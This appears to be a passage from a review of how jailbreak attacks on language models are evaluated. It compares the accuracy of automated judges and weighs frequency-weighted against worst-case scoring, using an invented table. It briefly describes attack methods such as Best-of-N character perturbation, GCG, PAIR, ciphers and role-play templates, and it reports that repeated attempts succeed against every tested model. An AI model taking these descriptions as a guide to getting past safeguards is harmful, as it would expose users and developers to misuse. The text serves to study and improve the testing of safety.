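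*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The first has 400 replies to five kinds of attack, including JailbreakChat templates, GCG and PAIR. The second has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack and is harder to judge because it leaves out plain refusals. JADES, a judge that splits each harmful request into smaller questions, did best on both. It wrongly labeled 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful in the first dataset and 3.9% in the second.

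JailbreakBench's judge was among the weaker ones. Its published scores on the harder dataset imply that it flagged about 85 replies as successes, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 of the 73 that people had labeled as successes. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so the overall success rate was only slightly too high, at 26% instead of 22%. They may not cancel within each kind of attack. Mu reports results only for whole datasets, so they can't show whether any judge favors community templates or automated attacks.

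*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) breaks its results down by attack but includes no community prompts. The team ran five attacks on four models and had people label 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). The published percentages for harmful and harmless replies are swapped. The team also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and these judges did little better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in it as harmful, so the four judges would do better on ordinary data.

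Repeated attempts made the errors much worse. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 versions of a request with small random changes to the characters and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. With so many tries, the judge is likely to rate some harmless reply as harmful. The team corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. This correction moved Best-of-N from first place to last in one comparison.

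Researchers often run automated attacks many times per request but try shared templates only once or a few times, so this kind of error makes automated attacks look stronger by comparison.

Some judges make the opposite error and miss most successful attacks. Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that three language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks in the same set of replies. Two papers using the judges at either end of that range could report success rates that differ about tenfold for the same attack.

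### Typical use or the worst case

Even with better judges, researchers would still have to decide which attacks a benchmark should contain, and those who call for "realistic" tests mean different things by the word. Piet and colleagues mean attacks in the proportions that users send them. Golchin and Wetter mean attacks that are disguised, carefully made and unlike everyday prompts. Such attacks are more typical of a skilled adversary than of most users.

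Piet and colleagues justify testing typical use by saying that the most accurate test of a detector would run it on companies' own traffic, though privacy concerns prevent this. They also leave rarer methods such as GCG out of their main data. The advantage of this approach is that the score can be used as a forecast. If 2% of the attacks in the test get through and the mix of attacks stays the same, about 2% will get through in use.

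The argument for worst-case testing is that someone who badly wants an answer looks for whatever works, rather than choosing tactics at random from the traffic, and anyone can use a published method. For this reason, Creo and colleagues see the main danger in published attacks, since they think ordinary users rarely invent complex ones. Developers also can't assume that common attacks reveal the weak points, because some defenses in the Scale AI study resisted nearly all the automated attacks but failed against human attackers.

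The two approaches can rank models differently. In this invented example, three kinds of attack make up all the jailbreak traffic:

| Attack | Share of attacks | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| Persuasion | 9% | 10% | 15% |
| Cipher | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| **Frequency-weighted score** | | 6.3% | 12.4% |
| **Worst-case score** | | 90% | 20% |

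The frequency-weighted score multiplies each failure rate by the attack's share of traffic and adds the results. For model A, that is 0.90 × 5% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 6.3%, about half of B's score, so A looks safer by this measure. The worst-case score is the highest failure rate in the column, and by that score B is much safer.

A plain average over the three attacks gives 35% for A and 16% for B. Balanced benchmarks, such as the one from MLCommons, report something close to this average. It weights ciphers as if they were a third of the traffic, yet it doesn't show how badly A does against them.

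The frequency-weighted ranking depends on ciphers staying rare. If their share rose from 1% to about 9% and the other two attacks kept their relative proportions, the models would tie, and any further rise would put B ahead. One popular post with a working cipher could cause such a change, and this would be more likely if A were the deployed model, because users would soon learn what works on it. Users choose attacks partly in response to a model's defenses, so a mix recorded on one chatbot may not suit another.

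Frequency also leaves out how much harm each success does. In WildChat, most flagged messages were sexual, so a score weighted by traffic would mainly measure how well a model refuses erotica. A developer could estimate expected harm instead, by adding up

share of attacks × failure rate × harm per success

for each kind of attack. In the example, A becomes the more dangerous model once a successful cipher attack does about ten times as much harm as a success with either of the other attacks. But nobody has a reliable scale for comparing an explicit story with help toward a weapon, so the result would depend heavily on the developer's own judgment.

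Worst-case scores have a different weakness, which is that they depend on which attacks the testers know and how long they keep trying. Model B's 20% is the rate for a single attempt. If attempts are independent and every request is equally difficult, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time, which is almost as bad as model A's rate for one attempt. When Golchin and Wetter let their method revise failed requests, trying up to five versions of each HarmBench request, its success rate was between 90% and 93% on all ten models. That is strong evidence that none of the models was secure against a persistent attacker, but it is almost no help in choosing between them. A worst-case test meant to compare models needs a fixed limit on attempts, time or money.

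Which score to use depends on the decision being made. The frequency-weighted score is the right one for a company that wants to know how many bad replies from its storytelling chatbot its moderators will see next month, or for a developer checking whether an update has made ordinary use safer. Both also need a realistic sample of harmless messages, because false alarms will affect far more customers than jailbreaks do. A developer deciding whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs the worst-case score, since one success may be enough and an attacker will not stop at the most popular template. A company deciding whether a filter can be its only protection also needs the worst-case score.
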